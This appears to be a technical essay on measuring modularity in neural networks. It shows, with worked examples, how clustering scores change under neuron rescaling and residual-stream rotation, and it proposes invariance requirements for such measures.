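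The neuron graph is a single path:

y1 —2— h1 —2— x1 —c— h3 —1/c— y2 —2— h2 —2— x2

The sensible places to cut it in two are the two edges of h3. Cutting between x1 and h3 removes an edge of strength c and leaves groups with volumes 8 + c and 8 + c + 2/c, so the n-cut is

c/(8 + c) + c/(8 + c + 2/c).

Cutting between h3 and y2 gives the same formula with c and 1/c exchanged. At the values of c below, every other split scores worse than the better of these two.

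| c | n-cut, cutting x1–h3 | n-cut, cutting h3–y2 | h3 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.099 | 0.382 | y2 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.202 | either (a tie) |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.099 | x1 |
| 10 | 1.105 | 0.016 | x1 |

Changing c alters both the grouping and the score but not the network's outputs. Raising c from 1/2 to 2 moves h3 from one module to the other, and raising it from 1 to 10 makes the network look more than twelve times as modular. As c grows further, the n-cut falls toward zero, so by this measure the network can be made arbitrarily close to perfectly modular.

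Q has the same defect, and rescaling can also change the number of groups that maximizes it. At c = 1 the highest Q is 0.395, and both of the tied splits reach it. At c = 10 the highest Q is 0.434, which requires three groups: y1 with h1, x1 with h3, and y2 with h2 and x2. The strong edge between x1 and h3 puts x1 in a group with h3 instead of h1, the neuron that carries most of x1's signal.

### Fixing the incoming norm

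Filan and colleagues fixed the size of incoming weights when they trained networks to be more clusterable. Their regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss, pushes down the low eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which bound how well one can cut the graph. They point out that weights near zero make a graph easier to cut, so without that constraint the penalty would reward rescalings, which do not make the network "more modular in any real sense". In the example, gradient descent could lower the n-cut just by raising c.

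Their repair fixes the scale of every hidden neuron after each gradient step:

1. Collect the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one vector, and compute its length x.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/x, so that the vector has length √2.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2, so that the function stays the same.

They chose √2 to match He initialization, a standard way of setting the starting weights of ReLU networks. The procedure normalizes the layers in order. Correcting a neuron's outgoing weights changes the incoming weights of the next layer, which the procedure then normalizes, and any leftover scale ends up in the weights to the output units. The normalization includes the bias but the graph omits it, so the incoming edges of a neuron with a large bias can look weak however much the neuron depends on its inputs. For example, if a neuron has incoming weights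 of length 1 and a bias of 10, normalization shrinks those weights to length 0.14.

In a test on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on shrunken MNIST digits, the regularizer and normalization together lowered the average n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51. Seven of the ten regularized networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, compared with four of ten without the regularizer, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Filan and colleagues describe the normalization as a step they take when applying the regularizer, so the unregularized networks probably kept whatever scales training gave them, which may explain some of the gap.

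In the rest of the study, all the MLP scores come from the raw absolute weights, including those used to compare training with dropout, with L1 or L2 penalties and with no regularization. Shuffling does not correct for neuron scale, because it scatters a rescaled neuron's large or small weights over the whole matrix. Different training methods can leave neurons at different scales, so part of the difference in n-cut between, say, dropout and an L2 penalty could reflect neuron scale rather than how the network divides up its computation. Recomputing the scores on normalized weights would show how much.

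### The choice of convention decides the grouping

Fixing each neuron's incoming norm gives all networks in the same rescaling orbit the same score, unless some neuron has no incoming weights to normalize. This rule picks one representative from each orbit, but fixing each neuron's outgoing norm or making the two norms equal would be just as legitimate. The three rules give the following results on the example.

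| Rule for each hidden neuron | x1–h3 edge | h3–y2 edge | h3 joins | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm √2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | x1 | 0.136 |
| Outgoing norm √2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | y2 | 0.136 |
| Equal incoming and outgoing norms | 1 | 1 | either | 0.202 |

None of the rules depends on c, yet they still disagree. In other networks too, fixing the incoming norms leaves a neuron that barely affects the outputs with strong edges to its inputs and weak edges to its outputs, so clustering tends to group it with the neurons it receives input from. Fixing the outgoing norms tends to group it with the neurons it sends output to. Since h3 only passes a signal from x1 to y2, and nothing in the function links it more closely to either end, a tie is arguably the right answer. But a clustering algorithm has to assign h3 to a cluster, and its output does not normally show that the choice was arbitrary.

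### Where training leaves the scales

If training always brought neurons to the same point on their orbits, raw weights would carry a convention of their own. Theory gives some support for this idea. Let w be a ReLU neuron's incoming weights together with its bias, and v its outgoing weights. Rescaling does not change the loss L, so the loss has zero slope in the direction in which rescaling moves the weights:

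w · ∂L/∂w = v · ∂L/∂v.

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes ‖w‖² at the rate −2 w · ∂L/∂w and ‖v‖² at the rate −2 v · ∂L/∂v. These rates are equal, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant during training. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for every hidden neuron in networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU layers. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives it, with the bias included, from a general theorem that links symmetries of the loss to quantities that gradient flow conserves.

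The starting weights therefore affect the final scales. In the example, h3 has ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² = c² − 1/c². Suppose two training runs both learn the example's function, but this difference starts at 3.75 in the first run and −3.75 in the second. The first run ends at c = 2 and the second at c = 1/2, so clustering puts h3 in a different module in each run.

Du and colleagues argue that common initialization schemes make these differences small, so that training leaves the layers roughly balanced. The argument is strongest when weights grow a lot during training, and weaker where a layer's width changes abruptly. For example, Xavier initialization gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the layer's input and output counts. A neuron in the last of several 256-wide hidden layers, feeding ten output units, then starts with a squared incoming norm of about 1 and a squared outgoing norm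 of about 0.08. Gradient flow preserves this difference of 0.92, but it matters less as the weights grow.

Real training takes finite steps and usually adds momentum or weight decay (an L2 penalty). Kunin and colleagues show that these break the conservation law. Weight decay helps by bringing the two norms closer together. If the penalty shrinks every weight at rate λ, the difference ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² shrinks as e^(−2λt). But at a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 10⁻⁴, which Kunin and colleagues used for one of their image classifiers, a plain ReLU neuron would need about 50,000 steps to reduce this difference by a factor of e.

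At the minimum, the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is exact. Rescaling a neuron by c changes its share of the penalty to c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal, so a solution with unequal terms could be improved without changing the function. *PathProx* (2022) states this as a theorem for neurons in an MLP and channels in a CNN. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls the result the Neural Balance Theorem and cites measurements that agree with it in practice. The same reasoning applies to an L1 penalty. If that penalty covers only weights, the sums of absolute incoming and outgoing weights become equal, so each side contributes half of the neuron's degree in the graph.

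These results give limited reassurance about the scores of Filan and colleagues, who trained with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the update no longer follows the gradient and the conservation argument fails. The dropout networks that gave their clearest results had no weight decay to restore the balance. Pruning also depends on scale, because the usual schedule deletes the smallest weights in each layer, and which weights are smallest depends on how the neurons are scaled. Two networks that compute the same function before pruning may therefore compute different functions afterward.

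Scale also affects what a network learns. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) note in *Path-SGD* that shrinking a weight by rescaling enlarges its gradient, so small weights may grow very large while large ones hardly move. They initialized networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 ReLU neurons each, then rescaled randomly chosen neurons by factors of about 10, which did not change the functions the networks computed. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent did considerably worse from the rescaled starting point, and in many cases its errors were too large to fit on the plots.

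### Edge strengths that rescaling cannot change

One can also build the graph from quantities that are the same everywhere on the orbit, rather than choosing a representative from it. Neyshabur and colleagues developed such a quantity for an optimizer. It is the product of the absolute values of the weights along a route from an input to an output. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each route through it by c and another by 1/c, so the product stays the same. Their optimizer divides the gradient of each weight by a factor computed from the products of the other weights on all the routes through that weight.

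The same idea defines the strength of an edge as the sum, over all input-to-output routes that use it, of the product of the absolute weights along the route. One forward and one backward pass compute these sums for all edges at once. The forward pass sums the products over the routes that reach each neuron, and the backward pass sums them over the routes that leave it. The strength of an edge is the forward total at its start times its absolute weight times the backward total at its end. For the edge from x1 to h3 this is 1 · c · (1/c) = 1. For every c, the example's edges, in path order, have strengths 4, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the two cuts tie at an n-cut of 0.111.

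Under this definition, the strengths of the edges into a hidden neuron add up to the same total as the strengths of the edges out of it, because every route that enters the neuron also leaves it. The definition therefore counts both sides equally. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, all its edges have strength zero, whereas the raw graph would include its incoming weights even though they don't affect the outputs. A drawback is that absolute values hide cancellation. If two hidden neurons make exactly opposite contributions to an output, both have strong edges to it even though together they contribute nothing.

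*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the products along routes to ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, but not attention, and shows that they remain invariant under rescaling. It uses these products to compute path norms, single numbers that measure the size of a whole network. To get the L2 path norm of a network without max-pooling, one squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. In the example, the sum is 16 + 16 + 1 = 33 for every c, so the norm is about 5.7. A path norm cannot identify clusters because it does not record which neurons the routes pass through, and clustering needs the separate strengths of the edges.

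Scaling weights by typical activations is another possibility. Let s_j be the root-mean-square activation of neuron j over a dataset. The product |W_ij|·s_j measures how much neuron j typically sends to neuron i, and rescaling j does not change it. Rescaling i still does, because it multiplies all of i's incoming weights. To cancel that factor one must also divide by s_i:

strength = |W_ij|·s_j / s_i.

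Leaving out the division does not fix the problem. If x1 and x2 in the example are independent standard normal variables, the one-sided version gives the x1–h3 edge a strength of c and the h3–y2 edge a strength of 0.71. The best split still puts h3 with y2 when c = 1/2 and with x1 when c = 2.

For convolutional networks with batch normalization, Filan and colleagues use something close to the other half of the formula. They divide each channel's incoming weights by the running standard deviation that batch normalization keeps for that channel, then multiply them by its learned scaling factor. This cancels any rescaling of the weights that feed the normalization. But if a ReLU follows, multiplying the learned factor and shift by a positive constant c and dividing the channel's outgoing weights by c changes the edge strengths without changing the network's function.

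For standard normal inputs, ReLU(cx) has a root-mean-square value of c/√2. If we apply the two-sided formula to the example, dividing by s_i for hidden neurons and leaving the output units in their own scale, the edge strengths equal the weights produced by the rule of incoming norm √2. h3 then joins x1 with an n-cut of 0.136, rather than tying. Route products and activation scaling are therefore both invariant under rescaling but give different modules. Invariance removes the dependence on c but does not determine how strongly a neuron is connected to its two sides.

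Kim found a similar limit when ranking attention heads. In 66 tests on transformer layers, he rescaled paired matrices without changing the function and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In the median test, only one of the three heads remained in the top three. When he balanced the norms within each pair, or multiplied each gradient's norm by the norm of its weights, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. He also reports that balanced scores can consistently select heads whose removal harms accuracy.

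### The within-cluster share of weight

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score that they can also add to a training loss. For one weight matrix and a given assignment of its input and output neurons to clusters, the score is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

A high C indicates high modularity, and random clustering into k clusters gives a C of about 1/k. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary loss, their best clustering with k = 2 had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. They conclude that ordinary training produces highly entangled clusters.

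Permuting neurons or multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change C, but rescaling individual neurons can. Let p_i be the fraction of neuron i's squared incoming weight that comes from its own cluster. Then C is the average of the p_i, weighted by each neuron's squared incoming norm. Rescaling can set these norms to any positive values, so it can move C to any value strictly between the lowest and highest p_i in the layer without changing the function or the clusters.

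In the example, if h3 belongs with y2, then h1 and h2 have p = 1 and h3 has p = 0. The input matrix has C = 8/(8 + c²), which is 0.97 at c = 1/2, 0.89 at c = 1, and 0.07 at c = 10. The output matrix has C = 1 for every c, since the large weight from h3 to y2 lies inside a cluster. Shrinking c therefore brings the input matrix's C arbitrarily close to 1 without lowering the output matrix's. If a training loss rewards C directly, gradient descent can raise C by rescaling neurons, which Filan and colleagues prevented by normalizing. Giving every hidden neuron the same incoming norm would also prevent it here, since C for the input matrix would then be the plain average of the p_i.

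The ambiguity disappears when every weight between clusters is exactly zero, because C then equals 1 and no rescaling can make a zero weight non-zero. Golechha and colleagues report that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) solved the task with every component completely clusterable. This result holds at any scale if the remaining weights between clusters are truly zero. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia, language models whose GELU neurons allow no rescaling. However, the MLP matrices in those models connect the neurons to the residual stream, whose coordinates can be rotated.

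## What does rotating the residual stream do to the clusters?

If no weights connect two modules, they stay completely separate under any rescaling, but rotating the residual stream can destroy this separation without changing the network's function. The rotation replaces each coordinate of the stream with a mixture of coordinates, so the zero weights between the modules usually become nonzero.

The problem arises when the graph has a node for each residual coordinate. Applying the method of Filan and colleagues directly to a transformer would create such nodes, because every attention and MLP matrix has the residual stream as its input or output.

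Permuting or rescaling a graph keeps the same nodes and changes only their order or edge strengths. After a rotation R, however, the new first coordinate is R_11·x_1 + R_12·x_2 + …, which corresponds to no single node of the old graph, so it makes no sense to ask whether a coordinate stayed in its cluster. One can still compare the overall scores. One can also compare the clusters of the neurons that write to the stream and read from it, because the rotation does not mix those neurons.

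### Two chains, rotated

Suppose two neurons, a1 and a2, write to a stream with two coordinates, s1 and s2, and two later neurons, b1 and b2, read from it. The writing matrix W_out and the reading matrix W_in are both the identity, so b1 receives exactly what a1 sends, and b2 exactly what a2 sends. The graph is two separate chains, a1-s1-b1 and a2-s2-b2, so its n-cut is 0.

Now rotate the stream by an angle θ between 0° and 45°. W_out becomes the rotation matrix R and W_in becomes Rᵀ. Each neuron's edge to its own chain's coordinate has strength cos θ, and its edge to the other coordinate has strength sin θ. If the groups are still the original chains, each has volume 4(cos θ + sin θ), and edges of total strength 4 sin θ run between them. The n-cut is therefore

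2 sin θ / (cos θ + sin θ).

This is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix D⁻¹L, and no division into two groups can have a lower n-cut. The score therefore did not rise because a clustering algorithm missed a better split. The table shows the n-cut, Q, and the within-cluster share C of Golechha and colleagues (calculated for W_out) for the split into the original chains.

| θ | cos θ | sin θ | n-cut | Q | C |
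|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

At 45° all eight edges have the same strength, so a1 is linked no more closely to b1 than to b2, and C has fallen to the value expected of random clusters. Beyond 45°, the two coordinates swap groups and the score improves again, returning to 0 at 90°, where the rotation only exchanges the coordinates and flips a sign.

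The graph shows misleading connections because it ignores signs. After the rotation, a2 reaches b1 by two routes, one through each coordinate. The products of the weights along these routes are −sin θ cos θ and +sin θ cos θ, so they cancel and b1 still receives nothing from a2. The graph uses absolute values, so it counts the routes as two connections. The route products that solved the rescaling problem also use absolute values and don't help here. They multiply every edge in the example by the same factor, cos θ + sin θ, which leaves the n-cut unchanged. Squaring the weights keeps each neuron's total edge strength constant, but the n-cut of the chains still rises to 2 sin²θ.

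The effect is stronger in a larger stream. A random rotation of a stream with d coordinates spreads a weight of 1 on a single coordinate into d weights of typical size 1/√d. Their absolute values add up to about √(2d/π), which is 22 for d = 768, so the neuron's degree grows 22-fold. If the stream originally held 768 separate chains, they could be divided into 12 groups with an n-cut of 0. After the rotation, 12 equal groups of chains would score about 11, the same as in a graph with no structure.

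The function hardly changes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of a trained transformer with RMSNorm. The test loss, about 3.02 nats for their baseline model, changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. (Training does make some coordinates unusual, but the rotated model did not need them to keep their places.)

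### Virtual weights

The repair is to remove the coordinates from the graph. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that since the stream is a sum of what all earlier components wrote, one can multiply it out. The product of a later component's reading matrix and an earlier component's writing matrix,

V = W_in W_out,

gives the virtual weights between them. They describe how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote. Under a rotation, V becomes W_in Rᵀ R W_out, which equals W_in W_out, so V does not change.

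The virtual weight from neuron j to neuron i is the dot product r_i · w_j of i's read vector and j's write vector. It depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, which stay the same when the whole stream is rotated. In the example, V is the identity at every θ, so the graph has only two edges, a1 to b1 and a2 to b2, each of strength 1, and its n-cut is always 0. Multiplying the matrices adds the two routes from a2 to b1 before any absolute value is taken, so the routes cancel as they do in the network.

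Unlike the neuron graph of an MLP, this graph has edges between distant layers. A neuron in layer 2 writes to the stream that layers 3 to 12 read from, so it has virtual weights to neurons in all of them.

Elhage and colleagues have another reason for preferring virtual weights to the stream itself. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and just as many neurons will read from it later. Each coordinate has to carry signals for many neurons, so it would be a poor fit for any single module.

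In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) use coarser nodes. They represent a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and whose edges are the pathways between them through the residual stream. They use this graph to find circuits, which are small sets of pathways that are enough to reproduce a particular behaviour.

### Heads and their internal axes

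Attention heads have their own coordinates for queries, keys and values. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1,473,409 directions in which GPT-2's weights can change without changing its function, equal to about 1.3% of the model's 117 million parameters. A fifth of these directions come from rotating the residual stream, and the rest come from the heads' internal spaces.

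A head's value space permits any invertible map, including maps that stretch and shear, and these can mislead a clustering algorithm more badly than a rotation can. Suppose a head carries two signals, x1 and x2, through a two-dimensional value space and writes them out unchanged as y1 and y2, with both W_V and W_O equal to the identity. Now replace W_V with N and W_O with N⁻¹, where

N = [1 t; 0 1] and N⁻¹ = [1 −t; 0 1],

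with a semicolon separating the rows. The head does the same thing as before, but the graph has two new edges of strength t. One runs from x2 to the first internal coordinate, and the other from the second internal coordinate to y1. At t = 10, the split into the original chains has an n-cut of 1.67. A split that puts both inputs and the first coordinate in one group, and both outputs and the second coordinate in the other, has an n-cut of 0.17. Its formula is 2/(2 + t), so by increasing t one can make the head look almost perfectly modular, with groups that separate each output from the only input it depends on.

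The products W_O W_V and W_QᵀW_K do not contain these internal axes. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) list both as the invariants of a head's internal symmetries. They propose rebuilding attention and its training around such quantities but have not tested an implementation. Rotating the stream still turns the products into R W_O W_V Rᵀ and R W_QᵀW_K Rᵀ. This changes their individual entries, so a rotation-invariant graph cannot use those entries as edges. Rotation does not change the products' norms, traces, eigenvalues or singular values, or the strengths of their connections with other components. A graph with neurons and heads as nodes can therefore use the following edge strengths, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries (the Frobenius norm, for a matrix).

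| From | To | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron j | Neuron i | \|r_i · w_j\| |
| Neuron j | Head, through its values | ‖W_O W_V w_j‖ |
| Neuron j | Head, through its keys | ‖W_QᵀW_K w_j‖ |
| Neuron j | Head, through its queries | ‖W_KᵀW_Q w_j‖ |
| Head | Neuron i | ‖r_iᵀ W_O W_V‖ |
| Head 1 | Head 2, through its keys | ‖(W_QᵀW_K of head 2)(W_O W_V of head 1)‖ |

Head-to-head edges through queries and values follow the same pattern. With RoPE, W_QᵀW_K has to become W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K for each distance Δ between tokens.

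Elhage and colleagues introduced the head-to-head strengths, which they called composition scores. Each score is the norm of the product of two matrices, divided by the norms of those two matrices, minus the score expected for random matrices of the same shapes. They computed these scores for a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The strongest links ran from a head that mostly attends to the previous token to the keys of several induction heads. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. At first, these links appeared to be the only significant composition in the model.

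They later found a bug in their code. Instead of the norm of W_QᵀW_K W_O W_V, it had computed the norm of a rearranged product such as W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ, with one factor moved from the front to the back. This move preserves traces and eigenvalues, but not the Frobenius norm. The correct norm stays the same if one changes the axes of the query and key spaces by an invertible M, but the rearranged product X becomes MXM⁻¹, and its norm generally changes. The corrected scores showed more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

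### Predicting what a head does from its weights

If invariants describe a head's function, they should predict something about its behaviour. Bento tested one such invariant. In a model with RoPE, one can split a head's score for two tokens Δ positions apart into a part that ignores position and a part that depends on it:

W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K = W_QᵀW_K + P(Δ), with P(Δ) = W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K.

Bento defines ρ as the average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖² over distances Δ that are powers of two, up to the context length. It measures how much the head's scores can vary with position, relative to how much they depend on content. Rotating the stream, changing the head's axes in any way that RoPE allows, and scaling W_Q or W_K all leave ρ unchanged. Rotating the stream preserves the norms of P(Δ) and W_QᵀW_K, and changing the axes preserves P(Δ) and W_QᵀW_K themselves.

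An induction head matches content wherever it occurs, so it should have a low ρ. Bento used repeated random sequences to measure how strongly each head behaved like an induction head in four language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. He then compared these measurements with ρ, which he had computed without running the models.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
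|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The weights alone therefore contain information about which heads specialize in induction. But ρ measures what a head can do. If ρ is 0, the head's scores cannot depend on position at the sampled distances for any input. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position on the inputs it gets, and Bento notes that a low ρ is not enough to make an induction head. ρ is also affected by adding a constant to all of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels, though Bento expects weight decay to keep these shifts small.

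Bento also tried to use ρ to extend a model's context length. YaRN is a method that adjusts the position rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying it to every head raised Mistral-7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. This is weak evidence for ρ, because adjusting any half of the heads might do less damage than adjusting all of them, and the experiment did not include a random half for comparison.

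Grouping heads requires a measure of pairs, such as the composition scores, rather than a single number for each head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) offers another pairwise measure, which compares the subspaces that the heads' weights pick out. Comparisons of this kind are also invariant, because changing a head's internal axes does not change the subspaces it reads from or writes to, and rotating the residual stream rotates all the subspaces together.

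### What virtual weights leave out

RMSNorm sits between writer and reader, so neuron i receives r_i · w_j multiplied by √d/‖x‖, where x is the whole stream vector at that token. This factor is the same for everything a layer reads at one token, so it does not affect the relative strengths of those edges, but it varies with the input and can differ between layers. If the stream's norm is five times as large at layer 10 as at layer 2, the same virtual weight has a fifth of the effect at layer 10.

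Under LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry of w_j also leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes r_i · w_j unless the entries of r_i sum to zero. Subtracting each write vector's mean from its entries before multiplying fixes this. Under either norm, the read vectors must also include the learned gains.

An edge into a head's keys or queries affects where the head attends, while an edge into its values affects what it moves. The weights do not determine how to compare the sizes of these two effects, so a graph that includes both kinds of edge needs a convention for weighting them. One option is to divide by the matrix norms, as the composition scores do, but this also discards real differences in how strongly heads write.

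In a transformer with 12 layers, 768 stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP, the size of the smallest GPT-2, connecting the neurons to the stream coordinates takes 57 million weights. Connecting the neurons directly to those in later layers takes 623 million, not counting routes through heads. A clustering algorithm that needed only the products W_in W_out could avoid storing these weights by multiplying by one matrix and then the other, but this doesn't work when it needs the absolute values of the products' entries. Writing out a head's effect from each token to each output takes even more weights. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues estimate that a single expanded W_O W_V matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

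A large virtual weight can connect two components that are never active together. When a stream carries more signals than it has dimensions, the read and write vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some dot products are large by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied these accidental weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization layers. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

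The largest direct weight from the token "IN" in this model is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues estimated how much removing each weight would change the model's output probabilities. By this measure, the "utions" weight was about a thousand times less important than the most important weights from "IN". Removing the least important 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while choosing which weights to remove by size worked far worse. Rotation therefore cannot change a graph whose edges are virtual weights, but some of its strong edges may barely affect the output.

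Removing the useless weights does not leave a sparse graph. About 48% of a random sample of the weights reduced the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Multiplying out the residual stream cancels opposing routes through its coordinates, but not opposing routes through different components. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model is strongly active only on newlines. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but the positions also affect it through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. A graph of absolute virtual weights would still show strong links from the positions to this feature, wrongly suggesting that position determines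 when it activates.

Tan and colleagues give a more general reason why separate edge strengths can mislead. If two pathways enter the same component, the effect of changing both can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. For small changes m₁ and m₂, the difference is approximately m₁ᵀHm₂, where H contains the second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input. The importance of one pathway can therefore depend on the input from another.

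Using attention heads as nodes assumes that each head is a unit of computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports evidence against this from decomposing a language model's weight matrices into simpler parts with specialized roles. Most parts of the query and key matrices had non-zero weights in every head of their layer, and none lay in a single head. If computations are spread out like this, a graph with heads as nodes would combine parts that do different things in one node and split a part that does one thing across several nodes.

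Using virtual weights does not remove the rescaling freedom of ReLU neurons and SwiGLU channels. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by c multiplies its incoming virtual weights by c and divides its outgoing ones by c, which can change its cluster, just as in an MLP. Fixing the norm of each neuron's read vector still works if the norm is the ordinary length, which rotations preserve, but not if it is the sum of absolute values, which rotations can change. In the two-chain example, a1's write vector is (cos θ, sin θ). Its length is 1 at every angle, but its absolute values add up to 1 at 0° and 1.41 at 45°.

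## What must a modularity measure satisfy?

Virtual weights remove the effect of rotating the residual stream but not the effect of rescaling neurons, while fixing the norms of incoming weights removes the effect of rescaling but not of rotation. Judging these partial corrections requires a list of the properties that a complete correction would have.

Let θ be a network's weights and biases. A modularity measure assigns θ a score s(θ) and usually a partition M(θ) of the network's units into groups. Let g·θ be the result of applying a reparameterization g to θ.

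1. **Permutation.** For every reordering g of neurons, channels or heads, s(g·θ) = s(θ), and M(g·θ) is M(θ) with its labels in the new order.
2. **Rescaling.** Where the architecture allows rescaling, it changes neither s nor M.
3. **Rotation.** Where the architecture has no preferred axes, rotating them changes neither s nor the grouping of neurons and heads. If the groups are subspaces, they turn with the space, so a subspace S becomes RS.
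4. **Dead neurons.** Adding a neuron that never affects the outputs changes neither s nor the grouping of the other neurons.
5. **Sensitivity.** Networks whose parts really interact to different degrees get different scores.

### The case for each requirement

The order in which a file stores a layer's neurons is arbitrary, so it should not affect the score. Taken strictly, this permutation requirement also rules out arbitrary tie-breaking. If two neurons have identical weights, swapping them leaves θ unchanged, so it must leave the partition unchanged too. An algorithm breaks this rule if it puts the two neurons in separate groups that also contain other neurons. To satisfy the rule, it would have to return every equally good partition instead of picking one.

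Scale and rotation affect neither a network's outputs nor the results of experiments on its neurons. Deleting a ReLU neuron changes the outputs by the same amount whatever its scale c, and deleting a transformer's neuron or head has the same effect however the residual stream is rotated. If a score depends on scale or rotation, no such experiment could confirm its result. *POUR* (2025), a study of removing learned information from networks, adds a practical reason to ignore rotation, since networks trained from different random seeds often learn representations that differ only by a rotation.

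The condition about preferred axes is just as important. Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons changes the function the network computes, so a measure should allow the score to change too.

Dead neurons can make a network look modular. The two chains from the first section have weights of 4 inside a chain, weights of 1 between chains, and an n-cut of 0.4. Suppose each chain gains an extra hidden neuron that has one incoming weight of size w, from that chain's input, and no outgoing weights. Each group's volume rises from 20 to 20 + 2w and the cut stays the same, so the n-cut falls to 8/(20 + 2w). This is 0.2 for w = 10 and 0.08 for w = 40. Fixing the incoming norms would limit w, but adding more such neurons would still lower the n-cut.

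A neuron like this stays in the graph of Filan and colleagues, which omits only neurons without any weights. Route products give its edges a strength of zero, but they do not detect a neuron whose bias keeps it switched off, and no score that omits the biases can. If the inputs have a limited range, the weights and biases are not enough to identify every dead neuron, since ReLU(x1 − 100) is dead only if x1 never exceeds 100.

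Sensitivity has to be on the list because a score that is always 7 meets the other four requirements perfectly.

The following table applies these requirements, apart from sensitivity, to the n-cut of four graphs from the previous sections.

| Edge strengths | Reordering | Rescaling | Rotating the stream | Adding dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | no effect | changes it | changes it | changes it |
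| Absolute weights, incoming norms fixed | no effect | no effect | changes it | changes it |
| Route products | no effect | no effect | changes it | no effect if the outgoing weights are zero |
| Virtual weights | no effect | changes it | no effect | changes it |

### Constraints that start from the idea of a module

*Selection Theorems*, a series of Alignment Forum posts by CallumMcDougall and colleagues (2022), proposes four constraints on a modularity measure, based on intuitions about modules rather than on symmetries.

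A modularity measure should score partitions of a network, and the network's score should be that of its best partition. The n-cut and Q both work this way.

The score should also give sensible results in extreme cases. Modularity is perfect when modules do not communicate at all, and absent when every pair of modules shares as much information as any other, so that no division is better than the rest. One problem noted in the series is that a single module containing the whole network would count as perfectly modular. The n-cut has this problem because one group containing everything scores 0, the best possible value, so the user has to fix the number of groups. For the same partition, Q is 1 − 1² = 0, which means no modularity.

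Modules should contain smaller modules, as organs contain cells. A single n-cut with twelve groups describes only one level. Filan and colleagues reran their pruned MLPs with other numbers of groups and compared each network with 320 shuffles. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, at least seven of the ten networks in every condition had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, but with two groups none did. However, each clustering was computed separately, so the ten groups need not fit inside the four.

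Finally, the score should depend on how information flows through the network, not on its architecture. The series gives the example of a node that never activates, which repeats the dead-neuron requirement. It also mentions connections that always cancel each other, a case that none of the listed symmetries covers. It criticizes the n-cut for ignoring biases. The series later questions whether neurons are the right units and considers defining modules as subspaces instead.

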